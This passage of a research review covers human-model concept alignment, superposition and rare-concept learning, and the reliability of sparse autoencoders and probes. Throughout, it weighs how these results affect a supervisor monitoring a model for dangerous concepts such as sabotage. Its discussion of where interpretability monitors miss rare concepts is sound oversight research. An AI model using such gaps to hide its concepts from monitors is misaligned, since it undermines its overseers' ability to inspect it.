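Models that learn from language may have more human-like reasons for their choices. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million choices about the same 1,854 objects from language models and from multimodal models, which also take images. They found 66 properties that people could interpret. The models' representations also aligned with activity in brain regions that respond to bodies, faces and places. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with people's, though they are "not identical to human ones". Xinhua (2025), the Chinese news agency, reports that the multimodal models matched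 human choices better than the others did. This closer match is stronger evidence of human-like reasons than the interpretable properties are, since VGG-16 had interpretable properties too.

### Comparisons within and across categories

THINGS mixes easy and hard comparisons, so a single score can't show which kind a model fails. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, collected a new set of human judgments, called Levels, that separates the two. To try to improve the models, they also fitted a "teacher" model to THINGS judgments, on which it reached 61.7% against a ceiling of 66.7%. They then used the teacher to label triplets of ImageNet photographs and trained other vision models on those labels.

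| What the triplet tests | Models before this training | Models after it | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Subtle differences within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Where one category ends and another begins | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

Before the extra training, the models could already tell categories apart. They were much worse at judging which unrelated things are more alike, and image and text models also agreed least with each other on these comparisons. The weakest model scored 36% on them, barely better than guessing. It placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours and textures, but after the extra training it placed them closer to other animals.

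Some trained models beat the human benchmark because Levels counts the majority's choice as correct. If 62% of people choose the majority answer, a typical person scores 62%, but a model that always predicts the majority scores 100%. These models match the majority more often than a typical person does, which doesn't mean their concepts are better.

People can therefore increase agreement by supplying judgments, and the improvement carries over to photographs that nobody judged. But the gains were largest for broad comparisons. On subtle differences, the best score stayed at 63%, three points below the benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, language models that also take images, did about as well as the better vision models did before their extra training. Google has since released stronger models, so the Gemini results may understate current agreement.

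### Concrete words and the senses

Researchers can use words to study concepts that photographs can't show. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) chose 40 German nouns that ranged from concrete to abstract. Forty people split the 9,880 possible triplets of these nouns, so each triplet was judged once. The similarities between nouns based on these judgments were compared with those from five language models, and the correlations ranged from 0.14 for GPT-2 to 0.53 for word2vec, an older and much simpler model.

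Iaia and colleagues then used a linear method to remove information about how concrete a word is from each model's representations. The correlations fell by 20.6% on average. Removing information about word frequency, length or similarity of spelling lowered no correlation by more than 7.6%. People and models therefore both separate concrete words from abstract ones, and this distinction accounts for part of their agreement. The result doesn't show that they agree more about concrete words than about abstract ones. Testing that would require separate scores for the two groups.

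Iaia and colleagues conclude that people and models converge on concreteness "but not on other dimensions". That seems too strong, since about four-fifths of the correlation remained after they removed concreteness. They also chose the nouns to vary in concreteness, which would make concreteness matter more than in a random selection. For GPT-2 and BERT, they used only the numbers that represent a word before the network processes it, so these models' low scores are weak evidence of what modern language models compute.

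*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people with language models on about 4,442 words. The models resembled people on aspects of meaning such as emotion, but not on those that depend on the senses or movement. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), links GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 to GPT-4's training on images.

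This is somewhat encouraging for concepts such as betrayal, which depend more on emotion and social relations than on touch or smell. But ratings capture only a few aspects of a concept, so two people can both rate lying as unpleasant and still disagree about which statements are lies.

### Word frequency

Few studies directly test whether agreement falls as words become less frequent. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) did so in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*. They asked four OpenAI models to rate how strongly people experience each of 3,611 words through sight, hearing, touch, smell, taste and sensations inside the body. They compared each word's six ratings with the average human ratings, using a distance that is 0 when the two sets are identical.

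Less frequent words had slightly larger distances for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The correlations between frequency and distance were −0.064, −0.073 and −0.065, so frequency accounts for about half a percent of the variation in distance. For GPT-4o, the average distance was 0.058 for the more frequent half of the words and 0.064 for the rest. Lee and colleagues found no significant effect for GPT-4, or when they compared one group of human raters with another.

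This test should have shown a larger effect if agreement collapsed as soon as a word became uncommon. But Lee and colleagues used only words that at least 95% of raters knew. The less frequent half averaged 2.46 on the Zipf scale, the base-10 logarithm of a word's occurrences per billion words. That is about once in 3.5 million words, or nearly three million times in ten trillion words of training text. The study therefore can't show whether agreement holds for a concept that appears only fifty times.

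It also tests only one kind of knowledge. A model might give an obscure surgical instrument sensible ratings for sight and touch because the instrument resembles other metal tools, without representing what distinguishes it from them. Such ratings also don't show how often a concept must appear before a network stores it separately.

### Disagreement among people

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) describes an experiment in which Martí and colleagues asked people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Two people picked at random were as likely to disagree about a given concept as to agree. Martí and colleagues estimated that the probability of people having more than one concept for the same word averaged 0.43 for common animals and 0.69 for American politicians.

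A model therefore cannot agree perfectly with everyone, and agreeing with the average may not be useful. Suppose half of a group places penguins near finches, as birds, and the other half places them near seals, as sea animals. The average position is halfway between finches and seals, where nobody in the group would put penguins.

Murthy and colleagues also tested whether language models could reproduce how much concepts vary between people. They simulated different people by adding personal details to the prompt or making the output more random. None of the ten models matched human variety, and further training on preferences generally reduced the models' variety. A model might therefore agree well with the average person but poorly with the particular supervisor who judges its reasoning.

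A more realistic benchmark is how well one group of competent people agrees with another. Lee and colleagues repeatedly split the human raters into two groups and recorded how far apart the groups were on each word. GPT-4's distance from people was within the normal range for 83% of words, and GPT-4o's for 74%.

For high-stakes concepts, it matters which cases people and models disagree on, as well as how many. Two investigators may disagree on a tenth of possible deception cases, all of them borderline. A model that disagreed with them just as often, but on clear cases, would be much more dangerous.

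### Why medium alignment gave the worst results

One might expect partial agreement with people to be better than very little. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, found otherwise for models that learn a new category from a few examples. Their theory imagines a teacher who describes a new object by answering questions such as "Is it closer to A than to B?" Because the learner represents objects differently, each answer is wrong from the learner's point of view with probability $\epsilon$. The useful information in one answer, in bits, is

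$$C(\epsilon) = 1 + \epsilon \log_2 \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

With no mismatch, each answer provides one bit. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ it provides 0.53 bits, so the learner needs about twice as many answers. At $\epsilon = 0.4$ the learner needs about 34 times as many as with no mismatch, and at $\epsilon = 0.5$ the answers are useless. Above 0.5 they become informative again, because a learner who knows that most answers are wrong can reverse them. The number of answers needed is therefore lowest when $\epsilon$ is 0 or 1, and learning from a fixed number of examples should follow a U-shaped curve.

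Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments, then gave the models between 1 and 80 labelled examples of each category in a set of small photographs. The models that agreed most with people learned best, and those that agreed least did better than those in the middle. Agreement with people predicted about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from a single example.

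The U-shape does not imply that a supervisor is worse off with partial overlap than with almost none. In the theory, the bottom of the U is 50% agreement on questions with two possible answers, which two unrelated systems would reach by chance. A supervisor who shares most of a system's concepts is well above that point. The low-agreement end of the U requires a system whose answers are reliably reversed and a learner who knows it. The least human-like models in the experiment probably did well for another reason, such as having useful features that people lack. Such features help an engineer who wants accurate labels, but they leave a supervisor with a capable system that is hard to understand.

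The theory also uses one error rate for all questions, so it can hide failures on rare cases just as an average similarity score can. If answers are reliable on 95% of cases and no better than coin flips on the rest, the formula gives 0.83 bits per answer, even though the supervisor learns nothing about the remaining 5%.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured alignment on photographs of natural scenes and objects. It predicted learning less well for pictures of clothing, and worse still for handwritten digits. Agreement on everyday objects may be an even poorer guide to agreement on computer security.

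### What the object sets leave out

THINGS contains only concrete nouns for objects that people can easily identify in a photograph. This excludes abstract concepts such as justice, technical ones such as a weakened encryption routine, and strategic ones such as a bluff. Many of the excluded concepts also depend on context. For example, the same sentence may be a lie or an honest mistake depending on what the speaker knows, which a photograph can't show.

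Some studies use richer material, but it is still familiar. For example, *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) used the children's story *The Little Prince* and found common structure across languages in both models and listeners' brains.

The odd-one-out task could use written cases instead of photographs. A triplet might describe one engineer who hides a flaw, one who overlooks it and one who reports it late. Twenty such cases would give 1,140 triplets, and 25 answers to each would take 28,500 judgments, far fewer than the 4.7 million for THINGS. Technical concepts would need specialist judges, who are harder to recruit. If people disagree more about such cases, as they do about politicians, the ceiling on model scores will also be lower, and researchers will need more answers to tell a model's errors from ordinary human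 variation.

In some fields, a low score might not be a fault. Sucholutsky and Griffiths give protein folding and drug design as examples where human representations may not help and a model should instead match the laws that govern the system. A supervisor would still need some way to understand such a model, but training it to sort molecules as people do could make it perform worse.

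## How neural networks learn and store rare concepts

Lee and colleagues found that people and language models agreed only slightly less about uncommon words than common ones, but even the uncommon words may appear millions of times in the training text. A concept that appears only a few dozen times is a harder case, because a network has limited capacity for features and training uses it for those that most reduce the average error. Superposition lets features share this capacity. A feature's rarity affects both how much interference that sharing causes and how much storing the feature reduces the average error.

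### A small model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in networks small enough to draw. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, each of which stands for one feature. A feature is zero (absent) with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses $x$ into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

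$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the feature's importance, or how much an error on it counts. A feature can end up with a direction at right angles to all the others, with a direction that overlaps others, or with none, in which case $W_i$ is close to zero.

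Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five features of different importance, with room for only two dimensions:

| How often each feature is absent | What the network stores |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% of the time | The four most important features, in two opposite pairs |
| 90% of the time | All five features, as the corners of a pentagon |

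Opposite pairs work because of the ReLU. Suppose one feature raises $h$ and the other lowers it. If only the first is present, the network's estimate of the second is negative, and the ReLU correctly sets it to zero. Errors occur only when both are present. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) compare sharing one dimension between two equally important features, each either 0 or 1, with dropping one of them. If each feature is present with probability $p$, the average error is $2p^2$ with sharing and $p$ with dropping, so sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half.

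The same calculation with unequal frequencies, which is not in the paper, shows what rarity does. Let a common feature with importance 1 be present with probability $q$, and a rare one with importance $I$ be present with probability $r$, independently of each other. Then

$$\text{cost of dropping the rare feature} = I r, \qquad \text{cost of sharing} = (1 + I)\,q r$$

With $q = 0.05$, $r = 0.0001$ and $I = 1$, dropping the rare feature adds 0.0001 to the network's loss. Sharing adds only 0.00001, because the two features rarely occur together. Storing the rare feature therefore reduces the loss by 0.00009, while dropping the common one would increase it by 0.05. The pressure to learn the rare feature is more than 500 times weaker than the pressure to learn the common one.

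### Why being rarer than the rest matters

In the table above, all five features become rare together. A concept is represented less well when it is much rarer than its neighbours. Elhage and colleagues started with five equally important features arranged in a pentagon, each present 5% of the time, and made one of them rarer. At first the other four moved towards it and left it less space. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed abruptly to two pairs, with the features in each pair opposite each other and the rare feature not represented at all.

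The geometry suggests why a network can store many rare features and still drop one that is rarer than the rest. If it stores five features as the corners of a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by about 0.31. When one feature is fully active, the network's estimates of its two neighbours can be too high by up to 0.31. As the fifth feature becomes rarer, storing it brings less benefit, but the four common features still cause errors just as large.

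Features that often occur together can also merge. In the toy model, the network tends to store such features at right angles to each other, but if it has room for only one, it stores roughly their sum and loses the difference between them. If weak encryption and signs of intent to sabotage nearly always appeared together in a training set, a network without room for both could store them as a single feature. A supervisor who read that feature could not tell a saboteur from a careless programmer.

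In this model, a feature's importance is its effect on the training loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, suggests that rare features are natural candidates for sharing directions with other features, while safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. Ordinary training does not give features cleaner directions for being safety-critical, because the loss does not depend on what a supervisor needs to know.

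### Superposition in language models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) trains the toy model on features whose frequencies fall off steeply, as word frequencies do. In weak superposition, the network stores only the most frequent features, without overlap. In strong superposition, it stores all of them with overlaps, but the frequent features are nearly at right angles to each other and the rare ones overlap more.

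A layer of width $m$ can fit about $m^2/2$ features in the nearly perpendicular arrangement, or roughly 8.4 million for a width of 4,096.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They conclude that these models are in strong superposition. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to $1/m$, as the theory predicts.

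This is fairly good news for rare concepts, since it suggests that language models squeeze features together before they drop them. But the measurement treats each token (a word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary) as a feature. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, far fewer than 8.4 million, and nearly all are common compared with the concepts at issue here. The study doesn't show what happens to a concept that competes with millions of others.

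### When a relation becomes linear

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for a frequency effect inside real language models. They studied relations such as the one that links a country to its capital or a musician to an instrument. Each fact has a subject (Miles Davis) and an object (trumpet). Between reading the subject and producing the object, the model performs many nonlinear steps. For some relations, one simple formula approximates all of them:

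$$F(s, c) \approx W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the model's representation of the subject in a middle layer, $c$ is the rest of the prompt, and $F(s, c)$ is the representation from which the model produces the object. This formula is a linear relational embedding. If it works, the same $W$ and $b$ map Miles Davis to "trumpet" and Cat Stevens to "guitar".

To fit it, Merullo and colleagues took eight examples of a relation and measured how small changes in each subject's representation changed the output. The average of these measurements gives $W$. Because it tends to come out too small, they also multiplied it by a scale factor chosen for each relation. They then applied two tests:

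- *Faithfulness* is how often the formula gives the same next token as the model itself.
- *Causality* is how often an edit based on the formula changes the model's answer as intended, for instance so that the model gives the guitar as Miles Davis's instrument.

They relied mainly on causality, because a model that gives the same answer to nearly everything can score well on faithfulness.

The data covered 25 factual relations with 10,488 different subjects and objects. Merullo and colleagues excluded one relation because 74% of its answers were "Antarctica". The models were OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, whose training data are public, and GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. For OLMo, the researchers counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, across about two trillion tokens.

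The correlation between this count and causality was 0.82. Counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59) predicted causality less well, so it matters that the model sees the two together. Causality was consistently above 0.9 once the subjects and objects of a relation had appeared together often enough on average:

| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | About 1,000 |
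| GPT-J (6B) | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | About 4,000 |

The smallest model needed the most examples, although Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

The threshold appeared to be a number of examples, not a share of the data. Relations that passed 1,000 co-occurrences after only 41 billion tokens usually had a good linear form already. That count is one per 41 million tokens at that point, but one per two billion in two trillion tokens.

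How well a model learns a rare word may also depend on the rest of its training data. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tested small language models trained on 10 million or 100 million words. When a word appeared equally often in both sets, the models trained on more text learned it better, possibly because they had learned the surrounding words better. This fits the idea that a learner can build a rare concept from familiar parts.

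### Knowledge without a linear form

Below the threshold, a relation may have a good linear form, a poor one or none that the method can find. For example, a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time with five worked examples in the prompt, but causality was only 44%.

The model evidently gets many of these facts right without using a single formula that covers them. It might store each star separately, as in a lookup table, or use a rule too nonlinear for one matrix to describe. Merullo and colleagues leave open how it recalls the facts. Only two of the 24 relations showed this pattern, with accuracy far above causality, and both were infrequent.

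A linear probe can miss information that a network holds, so a low score is weak evidence that the network lacks a concept. In Shi and colleagues' toy example of two features in one dimension, the best linear readout explains only half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are. A readout with a ReLU explains about 99% if each feature is present 1% of the time.

This matters to a supervisor because probes and sparse autoencoders both look for directions. A network could use a rare concept correctly but store it in a form that these tools detect poorly. The star result raises that possibility but doesn't test it for a concept such as sabotage, because constellations are facts to recall, while sabotage has to be recognised in new cases.

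Linear structure can also reveal how common something was in training. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model on OLMo's linear scores and answer probabilities to estimate how often an object had appeared. When they applied it to GPT-J, 65% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% using the probabilities alone. A supervisor might use such estimates to find out which concepts were rare in a model's secret training data. Estimates of how often a subject and an object had appeared together were much less useful, although those counts best predict a linear form.

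### Obscure facts in larger models

Researchers have known for several years that language models do worse on obscure facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work by Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on a question rose strongly with the number of training documents that mentioned its subject. Tests from 2026 show the same pattern in far larger models.

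Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than 50. They checked the 8,913 references that came back against library databases. The quality of the references fits the formula

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ (no longer sparsity) is the number of publications on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The two quantities explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families. Smith and colleagues interpret the formula in terms of superposition: more examples strengthen a fact's signal, and more parameters reduce the interference from other facts. They acknowledge that the data fit this account without ruling out others. The number of publications is also a rough measure,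 because a larger literature contains more different facts as well as more repetitions of each.

In the middle of the curve, ten times as many parameters raised quality by about 0.22 in three of the four model families. Ten times as many publications on a topic raised it by about 0.08. By these figures, a model would need roughly ten times as many parameters to do as well on a topic with a thousandth as many publications.

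*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although small models have quickly caught up with larger ones on reasoning tests. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name a computer scientist's field and one real piece of their work when the scientist had 10–50 citations.

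Accuracy probably rises less smoothly with model size than Li's results suggest, because he removed questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. But other work supports the overall pattern. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that in biographies by Llama 3.1 70B, the share of correct claims levelled off at a much lower value for rarely mentioned people.

Facts are also a harder test than concepts. Li chose questions whose answers a model can't infer from anything else it has learned, such as the year a small museum opened, which takes about nine bits to store. The results therefore probably overstate how badly models handle rare concepts made of common parts. They are a better guide to concepts that depend on arbitrary details, such as the signs of poisoning by an obscure toxin.

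### Rare concepts in image generators

Models that handle images show a similar dependence on frequency. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five sets of training images and captions, and tested 34 models that either match images with text or generate images. Each tenfold increase in examples of a concept improved performance by about the same amount, so going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The pattern remained when they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, so near-copies of the test material do not fully explain it.

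Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for concepts that image generators produce too seldom or too often. They gave the captions of 10,000 real photographs to four generators, then ran the real and generated pictures through DINOv2. A sparse autoencoder broke the activations down into 32,000 concepts. For concept $k$, with average strength $\bar{\xi}_k$, the score is

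$$\delta(k) = \sigma\left(\bar{\xi}_k^{\text{generated}} - \bar{\xi}_k^{\text{real}}\right)$$

A score of 0.5 means the concept is equally strong in both sets of pictures. A score below 0.1 means the generator mostly leaves the concept out, as with bird feeders and DVDs, and a score above 0.9 means it exaggerates the concept, as with palm trees. Rare concepts scored further from 0.5 than common ones, especially those the generators left out.

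The study measures how strongly a concept appears across many generated pictures, not how well it is drawn, so a bird feeder with an impossible shape could still count as a bird feeder. Bohacek and colleagues measured rarity in their 10,000 photographs rather than in the full training data, and they give no figure for the strength of the relationship. The four generators (two versions of Stable Diffusion, PixArt and Kandinsky) are older models, so newer ones may do better.

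All four generators learned from the same large collection, LAION-5B, but different designs left out or exaggerated partly different concepts. The deviations of the two Stable Diffusion versions correlated at 0.82, while those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. If the same holds for language models, a supervisor can't assume that one model will handle a concept well because another does.

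### What scale changes

Larger models and larger data sets both help with any given rare concept. Doubling a network's width roughly halves the average squared overlap between its features, according to Liu and colleagues. Ten times as much text of the same kind contains about ten times as many examples of each concept. A relation that appears once in every 20 billion tokens appears about 100 times in two trillion tokens, which is well below OLMo-7B's threshold, and about 1,000 times in 20 trillion.

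Li reports that he and his colleagues have long asked new models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges from 2023, and by April 2026 several models could list challenges from several years.

But there are always rarer concepts to learn. *LMEnt* (2025) finds that 99.7% of the people, places and things in Wikipedia are outside the most frequently mentioned group. Smith and colleagues estimate that the frequency of academic concepts is proportional to their rank raised to the power of −1.23. On that curve, a model that can learn concepts ten times rarer than before can learn about 6.5 times as many concepts, but it still learns even rarer ones poorly. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe,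 Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of the field, likewise concludes that scaling has improved average performance while failures on infrequent knowledge persist, and that common tests hide those failures.

Scale therefore solves the problem for a fixed list of rare concepts, but for rare concepts as a whole it only shifts the problem to even rarer ones. Which of these matters more depends on what the supervisor needs. If the dangerous concepts are ones that specialists have described at length, such as known ways to weaken encryption, larger models should eventually learn them well. Developers can also speed this up by adding examples to the training data. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) did so because its models, with only 163 million parameters, could not reliably learn obscure facts from natural text.

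That remedy requires someone to know in advance which concepts will matter. An attack method that three security researchers described last month has few examples in any data set, and training a larger model on the same text would not add any.

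## Whether rare concepts can be found and matched across models

If a supervisor searches a network for a rare concept and finds nothing, the network may never have learned the concept, in which case it probably can't use it in a plan. It is more dangerous if the network did learn the concept and the supervisor's tool missed it. If a probe finds the concept and a sparse autoencoder doesn't, the autoencoder missed it. If neither finds it, both explanations remain possible, because the network may store the concept in a form that no linear tool can read.

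### Why dictionaries leave out rare concepts

An SAE is trained to reduce the average error with which it rebuilds a network's activations, so the value of a dictionary entry depends on how often it helps and how much. Suppose a concept occurs once in ten million tokens, and an entry for it would remove an error of 1 each time. That entry would lower the average error by 0.0000001. An entry that separates two kinds of polite greeting might remove an error of only 0.01, but if it does so once in 10,000 tokens, it lowers the average by ten times as much. A dictionary with room for only one of these entries will include the one for greetings. The network's own training has a similar bias towards common features, and even a rare concept that the network does learn can be missing from the SAE's dictionary.

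Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic encountered this problem in 2024, when they trained large dictionaries on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) reports that they found features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops and street intersections. Larger dictionaries included some rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens might need a dictionary of a billion features. By the same rough rule, even the less frequent words that Lee and colleagues tested would need a dictionary of several million features.

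### Purple underparts

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared SAE dictionaries with existing human labels for bird photographs, which covered 312 attributes such as bill shape and leg colour. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 entries on activations from the vision models CLIP and DINOv2. For each attribute, they then looked for the entry, or group of up to three entries, whose activity best matched the labels.

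In a dictionary of 256 entries, the search failed for "purple underparts". None of the four photographs that most strongly activated the chosen entries showed a bird with them. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to rarity, since few birds in the collection have this colouring. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. A dictionary with fewer entries than there are attributes will also lack dedicated entries for some common attributes.

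A dictionary with no single entry for a concept may still represent it through several entries. For example, it could represent purple underparts with one entry for purple and another for underparts. The matching method would miss this combination because it counts a group as active when any one of its entries is active, so a group made of "purple" and "underparts" would respond to every purple bird and every bird seen from below. The entries that the search chose for "orange upperparts" suggest that colour can be represented separately from position, since they responded to orange birds wherever the orange was.

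On average, probes trained directly on the activations matched the labels much better than any of the dictionaries did, so the networks held information about the attributes that the SAEs missed. This average doesn't show which of the two failures explains the result for purple underparts.

A larger dictionary does not reliably solve the problem. Even SAEs with random weights matched the labels better as they grew, because a longer list offers more chance matches. Such matches are especially likely for rare concepts, which have few positive cases. Klotz and colleagues therefore made 2,933 pairs of bird images that differ in one attribute and checked whether the matched entries switched on or off as they should. For one common type of SAE trained on CLIP, as the dictionary grew to 2,048 entries, it matched the labels better but responded less accurately to the changed attribute. The small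 collection of photographs may explain some of this, and not all other types of SAE showed the same decline.

### Dictionaries for one subject

Muhamed and colleagues tried to avoid needing a billion-entry dictionary by specialising an SAE in one subject. They began with a general SAE of 16,384 features for Gemma 2B, a small language model, and about 9,200 tokens of physics writing. They searched a large collection of web text for passages similar to this sample, collected 13.9 million tokens, and trained the SAE further on them. A physics concept that is rare on the web is fairly common in these passages, so it becomes worth a dictionary entry. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keyword, particularly when they tested the SAE on physics text in a different format.

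To measure coverage, they listed the ten tokens that each feature most promotes in the model's output. The specialised SAE's features covered a larger share of rare tokens than those of an SAE given extra training on general text. This shows that more of the rare words had a related feature, but not that the features detect rare concepts reliably.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed what training minimises. Let $L_i$ be the ordinary loss on example $i$ of $N$. The tilted loss is

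$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t} \log\left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t L_i}\right)$$

When $t$ is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the average loss. As $t$ grows, it approaches the loss on the worst example. Suppose 999 examples have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 2. The average is 0.102, so the bad example barely affects it, but the tilted loss at $t = 10$ is 1.31. With the tilted loss, training puts much more weight on fixing the rare failure. The resulting features cover more concepts but allow less precise control over each one.

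One test used a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses on only male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender alone. The researchers used just five biographies to search for relevant training text, specialised the SAEs on that text, and removed features linked to gender. Accuracy rose by 12.5% for the group the classifier had labelled least accurately.

A security team could do the same for weakened encryption if it had a few good examples. But somebody has to choose the subject first, so specialisation doesn't help find dangers that nobody has thought to look for.

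### Whether a second training run finds the same features

Paulo and Belrose showed in 2025 that two SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings can learn substantially different dictionaries if their random starting values differ. This makes a rare feature that appears in only one run hard to interpret. It may be an artefact of training, or a real concept that the other dictionary had no room for.

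In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained two SAEs on the same Qwen3 language model and paired each entry in one with the most strongly correlated entry in the other. The median correlation was 0.77, which gives a rough measure of how much the two SAEs disagreed.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trace part of the problem to the way an SAE computes the amounts $a_j$ of each feature. A standard SAE estimates them in one quick step with a learned encoder. These estimates aren't the best amounts for the current dictionary, yet training adjusts the dictionary to fit them. The alternative method, ConSDL, finds the amounts for each input $x$ by solving

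$$\min_{a \ge 0} \; \frac{1}{2} \Big\lVert f(x) - b - \sum_j a_j d_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j$$

The second term keeps most amounts at zero, but it also shrinks the rest, so the method recalculates the nonzero amounts without that term. It then updates the dictionary, with a penalty on features that are active together and point in nearly the same direction. The whole procedure takes more computation than a single encoder step.

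Choi and colleagues first tested ConSDL on artificial activations built from known features. Existing SAEs recovered the features well when there were few of them and all were about equally common. Recovery fell sharply as the number of features grew and as their frequencies became more uneven. For one standard SAE, the similarity between learned and true features dropped from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.18 with 12,288, even though all were equally common. ConSDL recovered almost all the features in all 16 settings, including those with many rare features.

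On real vision and language models, ConSDL improved agreement between runs by 17.6% for features and 35.9% for their amounts, compared with the average of six existing methods. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, but in artificial data, where they are known, methods whose runs agreed more on features also recovered more of the true ones (correlation 0.90). Agreement between runs is therefore useful evidence that the features in a dictionary are real.

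Agreement between two runs is less useful as evidence that a dictionary is complete, because both runs can leave out the same rare concept. The artificial data also favour the method, since they are sums of features chosen independently. In real text, many concepts tend to occur together.

### One dictionary for four models

Dictionaries trained separately can disagree across networks as well as between runs on one network. When Ognev and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each of four language models and paired the entries afterwards, the median correlation was only 0.43. When they then trained a single dictionary for all four, the results supported shared concepts much more strongly.

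The models were versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, which come from different developers and have roughly one billion parameters each. They divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers first matched stretches of text that were the same in all four. The shared dictionary has 32,768 entries. Each model has its own encoder, which turns activations into amounts of each entry, and its own decoder, which turns those amounts back into activations. In half the training steps, the four encoders jointly selected the 128 entries to use, and in the other half, one model's encoder selected them for all four. The loss also measured how well the amounts from each model rebuilt the activations of the other three.

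This dictionary retained 96.6% of the variation that the separate SAEs explained. When each model selected entries on its own, the median correlation between models was 0.79. At a typical token, all four models selected 59 of the same 128 entries, compared with about 3 by chance. This overlap was only about a tenth lower for rare content words. The researchers also labelled 90 entries once for each model, using that model's most active examples and without looking at the other labels. For 88 entries, all four labels named the same concept. The researchers had picked these entries partly because the models agreed on them, so the share would be lower in a random sample.

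Ognev and colleagues also found close matches among uncommon entries. Some entries selected between 20 and 99 times in 100,000 tokens had their 15 strongest activations at exactly the same positions in all four models. A researcher who labels such an entry in one model can reuse the label in the other three.

Very few entries seemed to belong to one model alone. At first, 1,144 entries looked this way because only one model selected them on more than 0.1% of tokens. A follow-up check covered the 66 of these with little or no measured correlation. Other models responded where the entry was most active in 41 cases, and responded weakly in one more. That left 24 entries, or 0.07% of the dictionary, of which 21 belonged to Gemma. Small samples can exaggerate these differences. Most entries that looked specific to one model in a sample of 20,000 tokens turned out to be shared, or too rare to classify,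 in a sample of 100,000.

### How far the result extends to rare concepts

The count of 24 says little about rare concepts, because it excludes every entry that no model selected on more than 0.1% of tokens. These make up well over half of the dictionary:

| Which models select the entry on more than 0.1% of tokens | Entries | Median correlation between models |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 10,776 | 0.91 |
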